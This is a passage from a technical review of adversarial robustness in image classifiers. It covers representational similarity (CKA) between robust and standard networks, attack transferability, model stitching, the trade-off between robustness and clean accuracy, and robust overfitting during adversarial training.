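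To explain why adversarial images transfer so poorly from robust to standard networks, Cianfarani and colleagues gave images made on a WRN-28-10 to both the source and the target network, and calculated CKA between matching layers. When both networks were standard or both were robust, the similarity was generally high in the early layers and fell towards the end. When the source was robust and the target standard, it fell sharply right after the first layer. They concluded that the transfer is poor because the perturbations distort robust and standard networks in very different ways.

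The table only weakly supports this explanation. Standard networks start with higher clean accuracy, so their accuracy after an attack makes them look more resistant than they are. Attacks made on the robust WRN-28-10 lowered accuracy from its clean level by 16 to 18 points in the standard networks and 18 to 23 points in the other robust networks. Attacks made on the robust WRN-28-1 lowered it by 26 to 32 points in the standard networks, compared with 17 to 19 points in the other robust networks. The clean accuracies may come from different training runs, so differences of a few points mean little, but there is no sign that attacks made on robust networks consistently work better on other robust networks than on standard ones.

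Attacks transfer by far the worst from standard to robust networks, where they lower accuracy by at most about two points. They transfer much better in the other direction. CKA alone cannot explain this difference, because for a given set of images it has the same value whichever network comes first. The target's robustness is a simpler explanation, because a robust network is trained to resist every perturbation within the budget, including those made on another network.

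A low CKA score between robust and standard networks on adversarial images does not show that the attack affected them differently, because their representations are already very different on clean images. A more direct test would subtract each network's clean activations from its adversarial ones and compare the changes. If an attack pushed the same images apart in both networks, those changes would be similar even if the original representations were not.

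### Later studies of similarity and transfer

Klause and Bunzel (2025), in *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks*, looked for a general relationship between similarity and transferability across 20 convolutional networks from the torchvision software library. They scored the similarity of each pair of networks by averaging CKA over all pairs of layers, and the scores ranged only from 0.32 to 0.57. They then correlated these scores with the success rates of 14 transferred attacks, using four kinds of correlation coefficient.

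No attack showed a consistent correlation across all the networks. There were signs of a correlation when the source was AlexNet, a VGG network or a DenseNet, but none for the ResNet and RegNet families. The correlations for AlexNet were strong but meant little, since the success rates behind them differed by only about seven percentage points. The size of the target network seemed to matter more. Transferred attacks succeeded 87% of the time on the largest RegNet and 68% on the small SqueezeNet.

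Klause and Bunzel had more success with a decision tree, a model that predicts through a series of yes-or-no splits. Given the similarity of two networks and the number of layers in each, it predicted the success of black-box attacks (those made without access to a network's weights) and Carlini–Wagner attacks with a reported accuracy of over 90%. But these attacks succeeded 92% to 94% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 3 points, so guessing the average every time would be nearly as accurate. The tree could also have used the layer counts to identify particular networks, so its accuracy is weak evidence that CKA is useful.

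Attacks succeeded about 87% of the time on the networks they were made for, yet ten of the 14 attacks had a higher average success rate after transfer to other networks. Transfer should lower the success rate, so the measured rates may include errors that the attacks did not cause.

*Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (Cox and Bunzel, 2025) nevertheless proposes choosing surrogates for security tests by their CKA similarity to the target, with at least one scoring about 0.55 or more and at least one scoring about 0.35 or less. Testing with a varied set of surrogates is sensible, but the paper reports no experiments, and the earlier correlations don't show that these thresholds separate dangerous surrogates from harmless ones.

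*Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models* (Li, Vu and colleagues, 2025) describes a more controlled approach, which trained pairs of networks with the same architecture and varied how much training data they shared. More shared data generally led to higher CKA. In another experiment, both networks were trained on the same pictures of coloured shapes and digits but with different labels, such as the shape for one network and the digit for the other. CKA rose as the labels covered more of the same properties.

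The 2026 version of that work, *Causes and Consequences of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, also tests transfer and reports that attacks transfer more easily between more similar vision models. This is better evidence of a link than the torchvision comparison if the networks again differ mainly in their data and tasks. It doesn't show whether the similarity causes the transfer. Two networks trained on the same task and images may rely on the same fragile features, which would make attacks transfer and also raise CKA.

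## Robust and standard networks compared, and the loss of clean accuracy

Robust and standard networks represent even clean images differently. Cianfarani and colleagues ran the same clean test images through a standard and a robust network with the same architecture, then calculated CKA between every layer of one and every layer of the other. They found very low similarity on CIFAR-10, ImageNette and ImageWoof. Similarity stayed low when they changed the width of the CIFAR-10 networks.

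Two networks can also differ because they started from different random weights, so a low similarity score needs a baseline. The same study compared standard Wide ResNets of different widths and found that their deeper layers were similar. Differences in width or random starting weights are therefore unlikely to explain the low scores between robust and standard networks in those layers.

### Similarity to the standard network by training budget

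Cianfarani and colleagues reported numerical scores for the last layer before the classifier. Each row of this table covers five WRN-28-10 networks trained against one threat model at increasing strength, and each cell gives the CKA between one of these networks and the standard network on CIFAR-10. The middle column is the default strength.

| Threat model (budgets) | Weakest | | Default | | Strongest |
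|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ (about 2, 4, 8, 12 and 16 out of 255) | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.12 |
| ℓ2 (0.25, 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2) | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| JPEG (6.25, 12.5, 25, 37.5 and 50) | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| Gabor noise (18.75, 37.5, 75, 112.5 and 150) | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Snow (0.5, 1, 2, 3 and 4) | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

Under the ℓ∞ threat model, similarity to the standard network falls steadily as the budget grows. Under ℓ2, most of the fall happens at small budgets, and similarity barely changes once the budget reaches 1. Adversarial training with small ℓ∞ budgets seems to move a network gradually away from the standard one, since the network trained at 2 levels is more similar to the standard network (0.58) than to the network trained at 16 levels (0.45).

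For the other three threat models, JPEG noise, Gabor noise and snow, even the weakest training brings the score close to zero, and stronger training changes it little. Every cell comes from a single pair of networks, so gaps of a few hundredths probably aren't meaningful, but the difference between these three rows and the first two is far too large to dismiss in the same way.

### Low similarity between two good classifiers

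A CKA of 0.27 at the last layer is surprising at first, because both networks sort the same images into the same ten classes and mostly agree. If both had gathered each class into a tight cluster, with the clusters equally far apart, their CKA would be 1.

It takes only one extra direction to bring the score down. Suppose that the standard network's last layer contains nothing but ten such clusters, which vary along nine directions with equal variance. Let the robust network have the same nine directions, each with variance $a$, plus one direction unrelated to the classes, with variance $b$. Then

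$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + b^2/(9a^2)}}$$

The score drops to 0.27 when $b$ is about $10.7a$, so the extra direction has 54% of the layer's variance. A linear classifier could ignore that direction and make no mistakes. Real layers are more complicated, but the example demonstrates that a low score between two networks doesn't show whether either could use the other's representation.

### Joining the front of one network to the end of another

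Stitching directly tests whether one network can use another's representations. A small trainable layer $T$ connects the first $l$ layers of a network $f$ (the front) to the layers after $l$ of a network $g$ (the end), and everything except $T$ stays frozen. If the combined network works as well as the originals, the end can use what the front computes.

The stitching layer has to be weak, because a stronger one could perform the task itself. In convolutional networks it is usually a 1×1 convolution, which applies the same linear map, plus a constant, to the channels at every position. It can rotate, rescale, mix or delete channels, but it can't combine neighbouring positions or compute anything nonlinear.

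Balogh and Jelasity (2023), in *On the Functional Similarity of Robust and Non-Robust Neural Representations*, stitched robust and standard networks in every combination. They trained $T$ to minimise

$$(1-\alpha)\,L\big(g_{>l}(T(f_{\le l}(x))),\,y\big) \;+\; \alpha \max_{\delta \in S} L\big(g_{>l}(T(f_{\le l}(x+\delta))),\,y\big)$$

The layer trains only on clean images when α is 0 and only on adversarial images when α is 1. PGD generates the adversarial images against the whole stitched network.

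Balogh and Jelasity's main experiments used ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The two robust networks came from RobustBench and had clean accuracies of 84.6% and 80.2% and robust accuracies of 56.7% and 52.1%. The two standard networks had clean accuracies of 90.7% and 93.7% and no robustness. They tried a stitch after each of the ResNet-18's eight residual units, always joining the two networks at matching depths, and repeated each experiment three times. They measured robustness with a reduced version of AutoAttack, which gave figures 0.7 to 3.8 points higher than the full version on the five networks they checked.

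### Which halves fit together

Balogh and Jelasity trained the stitching layer on clean images, joining the front of a robust network to the end of a standard one, or the reverse. Wherever they put the stitch, the combined network's clean accuracy fell between those of the two original networks. So robust and standard networks can use each other's representations to classify clean images, despite the low CKA between them.

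Robustness was much more fragile. It vanished when more than the first few units came from a standard network. It also vanished when both halves came from robust networks and the stitch was in the first half, so training even a single linear layer on clean images can undo the protection. For this reason, the more useful results come from stitching layers that trained on adversarial images too. This table summarises them for an even mix of clean and adversarial training (α at 0.5):

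| Front | End | Stitch near the input | Stitch near the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust | Robust | Keeps clean and robust accuracy | Keeps clean and robust accuracy |
| Robust | Standard | Loses robustness and some clean accuracy | Keeps the front's clean and robust accuracy |
| Standard | Robust | Keeps clean accuracy and some robustness | Keeps clean accuracy but no robustness |
| Standard | Standard | Loses clean accuracy, no robustness | Keeps clean accuracy but no robustness |

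Layers can therefore be swapped between two robust networks at any depth, but combining a robust network with a standard one generally loses robustness. The main exception is when standard layers replace only the last few units of a robust network, where they work as well as the layers they replace.

With purely adversarial training of the stitching layer (α = 1), the combinations that don't fit produce networks that assign most images to a single class, whatever the images show. When ten classes are equally common, a constant answer is right about 10% of the time and no attack can change it, so robust accuracy around 10% is a sign of failure rather than slight robustness.

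Balogh and Jelasity found similar patterns with a ResNet-50, a WRN-28-10 and a variant of ResNet-18, and on three other datasets, though they ran each check only once. The exception was that two robust WRN-28-10 networks kept more of their robustness when the stitching layer was trained only on clean images. All the networks were convolutional.

### Class clusters near the output

Balogh and Jelasity explain the exception by how the layers group the images. Near the output, both kinds of network gather images of the same class into clusters, so a linear layer can easily map one network's ten clusters onto the other's. Earlier layers depend more on the details of the input, which robust and standard networks handle differently. Balogh and Jelasity find the greatest difference in the middle of the network, where the layers do more than simple preprocessing but have not yet sorted the images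 into clear classes.

Their first evidence is a set of two-dimensional t-SNE plots in which the clusters become clearer from unit 4 to unit 8 in both kinds of network. Because t-SNE can exaggerate clusters, the plots are suggestive at best.

A better test joined networks trained on different tasks, one on CIFAR-10 and the other on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers that also has ten classes. If the last layers mostly deal with ten abstract clusters, those from a network trained on digits should also work in a network trained on animals and vehicles. The last few units were indeed interchangeable when a stitching layer was trained on the task of the network that supplied the early layers. This worked better when that network was robust than when it was standard.

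However, stitching near the output may succeed for a simpler reason. After the last residual unit, the end network has only a ReLU, the averaging step and the final linear layer left. Training a stitching layer there is almost the same as training a new linear classifier on the front network's features, which would be expected to work. Success two or three units earlier is more informative.

The position of the stitch also determines how many standard units an attack passes through, and each of them can amplify it. If the front is robust, a late stitch leaves only one or two standard units, while an early stitch leaves most of the network standard, so the attack can grow more. If the front is standard, it amplifies the attack before it reaches the robust end, and a linear layer can't filter it out. This would explain the pattern in the table without referring to clusters. The two explanations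 are compatible, and measuring how much a perturbation grows in each unit of a stitched network would show how much each contributes.

Image reconstruction gives some further evidence about what passes through the last layers. The method searches for an image that produces the same features as a given photograph. With a robust network the result resembles the photograph, but with a standard network it usually does not. Balogh and Jelasity tried this on a network whose first six units were robust and whose last two were standard, and the reconstructions were perhaps even better than those from the fully robust network. The last two standard units therefore preserve the detail that the robust units supply, and standard features seem to become hard to invert earlier in the network.

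### How far to trust a successful stitch

*Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021) distinguishes two ways to train a stitching layer. Task loss matching, the approach used in the experiments above, trains it to make the combined network classify well. Direct matching trains it to reproduce the activations that the end network would normally receive, without using the labels.

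Balogh and Jelasity (2024) later showed in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* that task loss matching can make layers look more alike than they are. They trained ten standard ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and tested how often each method matched a layer to the expected one. A layer should be most similar to itself within its own network and, as in the earlier test by Kornblith and colleagues, to the layer at the same depth in another network.

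| Method | Same layer, one network | Matching layer, two networks |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 100% | 96% |
| Direct matching, judged by activations | 100% | 93% |
| Direct matching, judged by accuracy | 100% | 66% |
| Task loss matching | 64% | 35% |

Under task loss matching, a different layer of the same network often scored as more similar to a given layer than that layer did to itself. To find out why, Balogh and Jelasity trained detectors to recognise activations unlike those a layer normally receives. The detectors usually distinguished the stitched activations from genuine ones, in many cases perfectly. The stitching layer had learned to produce activations that were unlike the end network's normal input but still led to the right answers.

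A failed stitch is good evidence that two representations are incompatible, because the method fails even though it can use unusual activations. The failure to preserve robustness across most of the network is therefore the firmest finding about robust networks. The successful stitches, including the late ones between robust and standard networks, are weaker evidence of similarity because they may rely on unusual activations. Repeating them with direct matching would show whether the standard network's later layers receive activations close to their usual ones.

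### Two accounts of the lost accuracy

One explanation is that robust networks have lower clean accuracy because of the data. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) constructed a simple setting where robustness and accuracy provably trade off, so no training method could avoid the trade-off there.

An example with invented numbers shows how data can force such a choice. Suppose a classifier has to tell class A from class B using 101 measurements. One strong measurement is +1 for A and −1 for B in 90% of cases, and has the opposite sign in the other 10%. The other 100 measurements are weak. Each averages +0.3 for A and −0.3 for B, with independent random noise of standard deviation 1. Averaging the weak measurements cancels most of the noise, so the sign of their average is correct for 99.9% of inputs.

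An attacker who can change every measurement by up to 0.6 can't reverse the sign of the strong measurement, but can move all the weak ones from the typical values of A to those of B. An attacked A then looks exactly like a clean B whose strong measurement is wrong, so no classifier can label both correctly. A classifier that ignores the weak measurements is 90% accurate with or without the attack. One that relies on them is 99.9% accurate on clean data but almost always wrong under attack.

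The other account concerns what networks learn from real images. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue that standard datasets contain many "non-robust features", patterns that predict the class well but that a small perturbation can reverse. These patterns mean nothing to people, but standard training does not discourage a network from using them. Adversarial training does, because relying on a feature that the attacker can reverse raises the loss. The network then loses the predictive value of that feature.

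In this account, a feature is any function that turns an image into a number. It is useful if the number tends to agree with the label, and robustly useful if it still does after the worst allowed perturbation. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) defines a useful non-robust feature as one that is useful but not robustly useful at any level. The average of the weak measurements in the example is a useful non-robust feature, because its agreement with the label is +0.3 on clean inputs and −0.3 under attack.

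Ilyas and colleagues supported this with two experiments, which *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) summarises. In the first, they trained networks only on adversarial images, labelled with the class the attack had aimed for. These labels look wrong to a person, yet the networks classified ordinary photographs well, so the perturbations must contain real information about the classes. In the second, they removed non-robust features from the training images. Networks trained on these images were less vulnerable to attack, even without adversarial training, but also less accurate on clean images.

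The removal experiment provides the most direct evidence about the lost accuracy, because it produced the same two effects by changing only the data. It doesn't prove that the missing features caused all of the loss, since any procedure that rewrites the training images may also remove other useful information.

The accounts are compatible. If real images resemble the example, non-robust features are the reason the trade-off between robustness and clean accuracy is unavoidable. But the accounts differ on whether a perfect classifier could escape it.

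### Whether the loss is unavoidable

*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) argues that a classifier could be both robust and accurate on clean images. Suppose that images of different classes are always more than $2r$ apart. A classifier could then give every point within $r$ of an image the same label as that image, and it would make no mistakes on clean images or under any perturbation up to $r$. The condition fails in the invented example because the classes overlap once the attacker has moved them. It is much more plausible for photographs, since people can still recognise the dog in an image after a perturbation of 8 levels, which suggests that the classes remain distinct.

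But the existence of such a classifier doesn't mean that training can find it with 50,000 images. The robust WRN-28-10 fits almost all of its training images, both clean and attacked, so it doesn't have to give up clean accuracy to be robust on those images. Its accuracy is lower on new images. This pattern fits a shortage of data better than an unavoidable conflict between clean accuracy and robustness, as does the smaller loss of clean accuracy in networks trained with millions of synthetic images. The evidence isn't conclusive, since a large network can also memorise a training set in which the classes overlap.

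*Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) found a related pattern among 18 standard networks trained on ImageNet, where smaller perturbations tended to be enough to fool the more accurate ones. By its fitted curve for ℓ∞ distortion, the perturbation needed to fool a network with 80% accuracy is about a third the size of that needed at 60%. The paper suggests that telling similar classes apart, such as breeds of dog, requires sensitivity to small details, which an attacker can exploit. None of these networks had adversarial training, so the pattern can't be a side effect of it. However, the networks also differed in architecture, so accuracy may not be the cause.

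### The same-class part of CKA

Cianfarani and colleagues made one direct attempt to connect similarity scores with the lost accuracy. It relies on the split of the CKA numerator mentioned earlier, with $C_1$ for pairs of images from the same class and $C_2$ for pairs from different classes:

$$C_1 = \sum_{i,j:\;y_i = y_j} K_{ij}L_{ij} \qquad C_2 = \sum_{i,j:\;y_i \ne y_j} K_{ij}L_{ij}$$

Here $K$ and $L$ are tables of the similarities between images, one for each layer. When a layer is compared with itself, the share $C_1/(C_1+C_2)$ indicates how much of its structure comes from similarities between images of the same class.

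Cianfarani and colleagues expected this share to be lower in robust networks. A lower share would mean that these networks group images of the same class less tightly, which could explain why they confuse more of them. The share was lower on CIFAR-10 and ImageNette, but on ImageWoof it was much higher in the robust network than in the standard one. They left this discrepancy for future work.

ImageWoof consists of ten kinds of dog, so fine detail should matter most on this dataset. If robust networks lose accuracy because they give up fragile details, and if the same-class share reflected that, the share should have dropped most clearly on ImageWoof.

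The measure itself may be the problem. With ten equally common classes in perfect, evenly spaced clusters, the share is 0.90. If a layer separates only one class and puts the other nine on a single point, the share is still 0.81, although the best possible accuracy is 20%. CKA squares the similarities, so one class that stands far apart can account for most of the total. A robust network that relied on coat colour could separate a white breed very clearly, confuse the others and still score high. This is only a guess about ImageWoof, but the calculation shows that the share doesn't measure how well a layer separates all ten classes. Linear probes would measure that directly.

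### What similarity scores explain about lost accuracy

So far, CKA explains very little of the loss of clean accuracy. Measured with CKA, robust networks represent clean images differently from standard ones, and the difference grows with the ℓp training budget. Larger budgets generally lower clean accuracy too, but this correlation doesn't establish that either change causes the other.

The comparison between threat models suggests that a network can often become very unlike a standard one without losing much clean accuracy. At the default strengths in the table near the start of this section, the Gabor network has a clean accuracy of 93.1%, less than two points below the standard network, although the CKA between them is only 0.07. The snow network has 90.2% accuracy and a CKA of 0.02 with the standard network. The ℓ∞ network is more similar to the standard one, with a CKA of 0.27, but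 its accuracy is only 86.4%. Five networks are too few to establish a general rule.

Stitching gives more information about the loss of clean accuracy, because it tests what a representation can be used for. Balogh and Jelasity cut a robust network in two and rejoined the halves with a linear layer trained on clean images. At almost every position, the stitched network was more accurate on clean images than the intact one, but less robust. In a ResNet-18, the added layer has between about 4,000 and 263,000 weights, compared with about 11 million in the whole network. So the robust network's features contain information about the classes that its own later layers don't fully use, and part of the lost accuracy comes from how those layers weigh the features.

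Stitching also lets the batch normalisation statistics adjust during the new training, which might have explained some of the gain. In preliminary tests on clean images, the researchers froze those layers and got practically the same performance, so this is unlikely to be the main reason. The experiment doesn't show that all of the lost accuracy can be recovered this way. A later linear layer can't recover features that the robust network never learned or that its early layers discarded.

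### Work on the trade-off since 2025

Recent papers have mostly looked for the cause of the loss of clean accuracy in the decision boundary. *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025) says it is widely acknowledged that adversarial training produces more complicated boundaries, which work less well on new images. Methods differ in how they treat training images close to a boundary. MAIL gives images more weight the closer they are to the boundary, whereas MMA trains on the close ones with smaller perturbations.

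Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, tested how much these images matter. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with the usual budget of 8/255 and counted an image as close to the boundary if a perturbation of 0.8/255 could cause an error. Reducing the training perturbations for those images, either to 0.8/255 or to zero, made almost no difference to robustness, and the reduction to 0.8/255 also improved clean accuracy. Reducing the perturbations for all the other images made the network much less robust.

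Some of the clean accuracy that adversarial training costs therefore seems to buy nothing. An image that fails at a tenth of the budget will rarely withstand the full attack, so training on it at full strength may distort the boundary for no benefit. Wang and colleagues offer a more elaborate explanation, a mismatch between changes in the input and changes in the representation. They propose that a hidden layer $h$ should ideally respond to a perturbation in proportion to its size:

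$$h(x+\mu\Delta) - h(x) = \mu\,\big(h(x+\Delta) - h(x)\big)$$

for every layer and every $\mu$ between 0 and 1, where $\Delta$ is the full adversarial perturbation. Half the perturbation should move the activations half as far, in the same direction. On this view a robust network should register the perturbation, provided that its final answer stays the same. This conflicts with the idea that clean and adversarial representations should be as similar as possible, which Ghofrani and colleagues favoured.

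They report that the method they built on this idea improves the balance between clean and robust accuracy over 14 related methods. The method doesn't test the claim about hidden layers, though, because its training penalty applies only to the network's predictions. The method perturbs two altered copies of an image and blends them, and the penalty pushes the prediction for this blend towards the same blend of the predictions for the unperturbed copies. A network could keep this penalty low even if its middle layers behaved quite differently from the equation.

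*Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) surveys remedies for the loss of clean accuracy, including extra unlabelled data, reweighted inputs, penalties on attention and changes to the labels. Other researchers update only selected layers or weights. The variety reflects continuing uncertainty about the cause. Extra data should help most if the loss comes from too few images, but no amount of data could close a gap caused by a conflict in the data itself. Training standard and robust networks on the same growing set of images, and plotting the difference in clean accuracy against the size of the set, would help to separate these two explanations.

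## Where robust overfitting appears during training

Standard networks usually keep improving on new images, or at least don't get worse, however long they train. In adversarially trained networks, robust accuracy on test images often peaks partway through training and then falls, while robust accuracy on the training images keeps rising. Rice and colleagues called this robust overfitting. A gap between training and test accuracy can exist without robust overfitting, since test accuracy may still be rising, but more slowly than training accuracy.

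### The fall after the first learning-rate cut

The learning rate sets how far each update moves the weights, and practitioners usually reduce it during training. When Rice and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mądry and colleagues, they cut the learning rate after 100 and 150 epochs (passes through the training images). Shortly after the first cut, the robust test error (the share of attacked test images that the network misclassifies) fell to 43.2%. It then rose to 51.4% by the end of training.

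The same thing happened on four datasets and under two threat models. In this table, the best error is the lowest at any epoch, and the final error is the average over the last five epochs.

| Dataset | Threat model | Best robust error (%) | Final robust error (%) | Rise, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 39.0 | 45.6 | 6.6 |
| SVHN | ℓ2, 128/255 | 25.2 | 26.4 | 1.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 43.2 | 51.4 | 8.2 |
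| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 128/255 | 28.4 | 31.1 | 2.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 71.9 | 78.6 | 6.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ2, 128/255 | 56.8 | 62.5 | 5.7 |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 62.7 | 85.5 | 22.8 |
| ImageNet | ℓ2, 76/255 | 63.0 | 94.8 | 31.8 |

(The paper's text gives the last budget as 128/255.) For ImageNet, Rice and colleagues continued training robust networks that other researchers had released.

Lowering the learning rate more gradually made the error curves smoother but did not prevent overfitting, and the lowest error was always higher than with a sudden cut. TRADES also overfitted, with its robust error rising from 44.1% to 50.6%. Wide ResNets of every width tested overfitted too, although their lowest error kept falling as the networks got wider.

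The remedy that Rice and colleagues recommended was early stopping, which means keeping the weights from the epoch with the lowest robust error. Choosing that epoch on the test images would be a form of cheating, so they held out 1,000 training images for the purpose and did almost as well. They compared early stopping with several other remedies, using an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10:

| Remedy | Best robust error (%) | Final robust error (%) |
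|---|---|---|
| Early stopping on held-out images | 46.7 | 46.9 |
| ℓ1 penalty on the weights | 48.6 | 53.0 |
| ℓ2 penalty on the weights | 46.4 | 55.2 |
| Cutout (blanking out part of each image) | 46.7 | 48.8 |
| Mixup (blending pairs of images and their labels) | 46.3 | 49.1 |
| Extra images labelled by a standard network | 40.2 | 47.1 |

None of the other methods had a lower final robust error than early stopping. Training with extra images gave by far the lowest error at any single epoch, but the error then varied so much between epochs that this method also needed early stopping to be useful. With early stopping, plain PGD training also matched TRADES. Its robust error on a WRN-28-10 was 42.3%, compared with the 43.4% that Zhang and colleagues had reported for TRADES under the same attack.

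The robust WRN-28-10 networks in the heatmaps of Cianfarani and colleagues had probably overfitted, so part of their contrast with standard networks could come from overfitting rather than robustness. Their robust test accuracies are between 44.2% and 48.9%. In the CIFAR-10 experiment of Rice and colleagues, robust accuracy peaked at 56.8% and was 48.6% at the end of training. Heatmaps of the same networks at their best epoch would show whether overfitting contributes to the contrast.

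### Memorised labels and small losses

Two early explanations disagree about which training images cause robust overfitting. Dong, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*, attributed it to the labels of hard images. Adversarial training pushes the network towards full confidence in the correct class, even for images so close to a decision boundary that the attack makes them ambiguous. The network fits the easy images first. Later in training, they argued, it memorises the unsuitable labels of the hard ones and becomes less robust on new images.

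Dong and colleagues' evidence was that overfitting disappeared at small perturbation budgets, where fewer images become ambiguous, and that the same images were hard for separately trained networks. The rank correlation between two such networks' losses was 0.85. They then added a penalty for departing from a running average of the network's earlier predictions for each image, which discourages the network from suddenly becoming fully confident. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, this raised the final robust accuracy under a ten-step attack from 44.9% to 54.8%, one percentage point below its best.

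Yu, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond*, also saw no overfitting at small budgets, but they attributed overfitting at larger ones to images with a small loss. In networks trained at 8/255, overfitting still occurred when they removed large-loss images around epoch 100, just before it would normally begin, but not when they removed small-loss images from the start of training. They argue that a network eventually becomes so robust that the attack on some images is too weak to be useful, and that fitting those images any further is harmful. Their method raises the loss of any image whose loss falls below a threshold.

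The two explanations may overlap. Yu and colleagues found that most of the harm came from images whose loss had become small only after epoch 100. Many of these could be the hard images of Dong and colleagues, which have a small loss once the network has memorised them. Removing small-loss images would then work like early stopping applied to each image separately. However, removing large-loss images at epoch 100 didn't help, even though it should have removed many of the hard ones.

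*On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2021) defines an image's difficulty as its average loss over the whole of training, so an image still counts as hard after the network has fitted it. A ResNet-18 trained on only the 10,000 easiest CIFAR-10 images did not overfit, while one trained on 10,000 random images did, and one trained on the 10,000 hardest overfitted even more. With the full training set, the loss on the hardest images fell fastest late in training, while the robust test error was rising. This supports the idea that fitting hard images late in training causes robust overfitting, although the hard images still improved robustness when training stopped early.

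Neither explanation accounts for why robust overfitting starts when the learning rate is cut. *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance* (2023) describes training as a game between the network's trainer and the attacker. A lower learning rate lets the trainer fit the data more closely, but the attacker gets no stronger, and the network begins to memorise non-robust features that do not carry over to new images. Weakening the trainer or strengthening the attacker reduced the overfitting.

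### Remedies in 2025 and 2026

*Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) calls robust overfitting a central failure mode of adversarial training, which early stopping and averaging the weights over many updates only partly relieve. Catastrophic overfitting is a separate problem that affects training with single-step attacks, in which robustness against multi-step attacks suddenly drops to almost nothing (*Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks*, 2025).

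More training images greatly reduce robust overfitting. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023) reports a gap of nearly 60 points between robust training and test accuracy in the last epoch of training without synthetic images. The overfitting shrank as more synthetic images were added. A diffusion model, which is a network that generates pictures by removing noise step by step, produced these images. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) also aligns the classifier's representations with those of a diffusion model, and finds that this further improves robustness on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

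*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) criticises most earlier remedies as heuristics. It changes the training objective so that the attacker and the trainer optimise different losses, and reports that this eliminates robust overfitting. If that result holds more widely, it would suggest that the usual objective is at fault. But researchers have not agreed on a cause. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) looks for one in features that several classes share. It finds milder overfitting at a perturbation budget of 2/255 than at larger budgets, which fits both of the early explanations.

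### Each layer over 100 epochs

To see where in the network representations change during training, Cianfarani and colleagues trained a WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs. After each epoch, they used CKA to compare a layer's representation of clean images with the same layer's representation at epoch 100. They did this at the end of each of the three stages and at the pooling layer just before the classifier. A score close to 1 means that the layer already arranges the images as it will at the end of training.

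The network's first two stages came close to their final state within about ten epochs in standard training, PGD training and TRADES. Cianfarani and colleagues connect this with the common view that early layers learn simple features, which take less time to learn. Early layers still settle first in adversarial training at the usual perturbation budget.

The early scores may overstate how settled these stages are. The first layers inherit much of their similarity from the inputs, so the first stage might score high against its final state even before training. Comparing the score after ten epochs with the untrained network's score would help show how much of the similarity comes from training. CKA could also miss later changes along directions with little variance. Freezing the early layers at different epochs is a better test of whether they have finished learning.

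During PGD training, the loss on attacked validation images began to rise after about 30 epochs, while the training loss kept falling. From then on, the last stage and the pooling layer became less similar both to their state at epoch 30 and to their final state, but the first two stages hardly changed. Cianfarani and colleagues took this as strong evidence that the later layers had overfitted to the training data.

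Cianfarani and colleagues also compared every epoch with every other epoch. In standard networks, a layer's similarity to its earlier self declined smoothly with the number of epochs in between. In wide robust networks, the last layer before the classifier resembled neither its early nor its final state midway through training, and similarity could drop sharply from one epoch to the next. The effect was stronger on adversarial images than on clean ones. They inferred that the weights had reached several local minima, sets of weights that no small change can improve. But a layer can change this much while the weights drift without reaching a minimum.

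Liu, Huang and colleagues also found that, in the last hidden layer, easy training images had much larger activations than hard ones early in training, and the hard ones caught up during the overfitting phase. They reported this only for that layer, so their result doesn't show whether earlier layers changed too.

### Width, budget and training method

The instability depends strongly on the network's width. A WRN-28-1 trained stably at every budget, including 16/255. It also overfit little, with robust accuracy only 8 points higher on the training images than on the test images. That gap was 37 points at three times the width and 50 points at ten times. Instability and the gap grow together, as they would if the instability were a sign of overfitting, but greater width could also cause each of them separately.

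When layers become unstable depends on the perturbation size. At 8/255, the later layers of the larger networks became unstable only after overfitting had begun. At 16/255, large jumps began very early in training and reached earlier layers. The second stage also took longer to settle. Robust networks can therefore have unstable layers for reasons other than overfitting.

One such reason may be that the gradients themselves are unstable. For a single training image, let $L$ be the loss on the clean image and $J$ the loss on its worst allowed perturbation. Dong and colleagues proved that for any two sets of weights $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$,

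$$\|\nabla_\theta J(\theta_1) - \nabla_\theta J(\theta_2)\| \;\le\; \|\nabla_\theta L(\theta_1) - \nabla_\theta L(\theta_2)\| + 2\epsilon K$$

where $K$ limits how quickly the gradient changes as the image changes. If the two sets of weights are nearly identical, the first term on the right almost vanishes, but the second does not. A tiny change in the weights can lead the attack to a different perturbation, which then pushes the weights in a different direction. The bound grows with the budget, in line with the greater instability at 16/255. It is only an upper limit, though, so it shows that gradients can be this unstable and not that they are.

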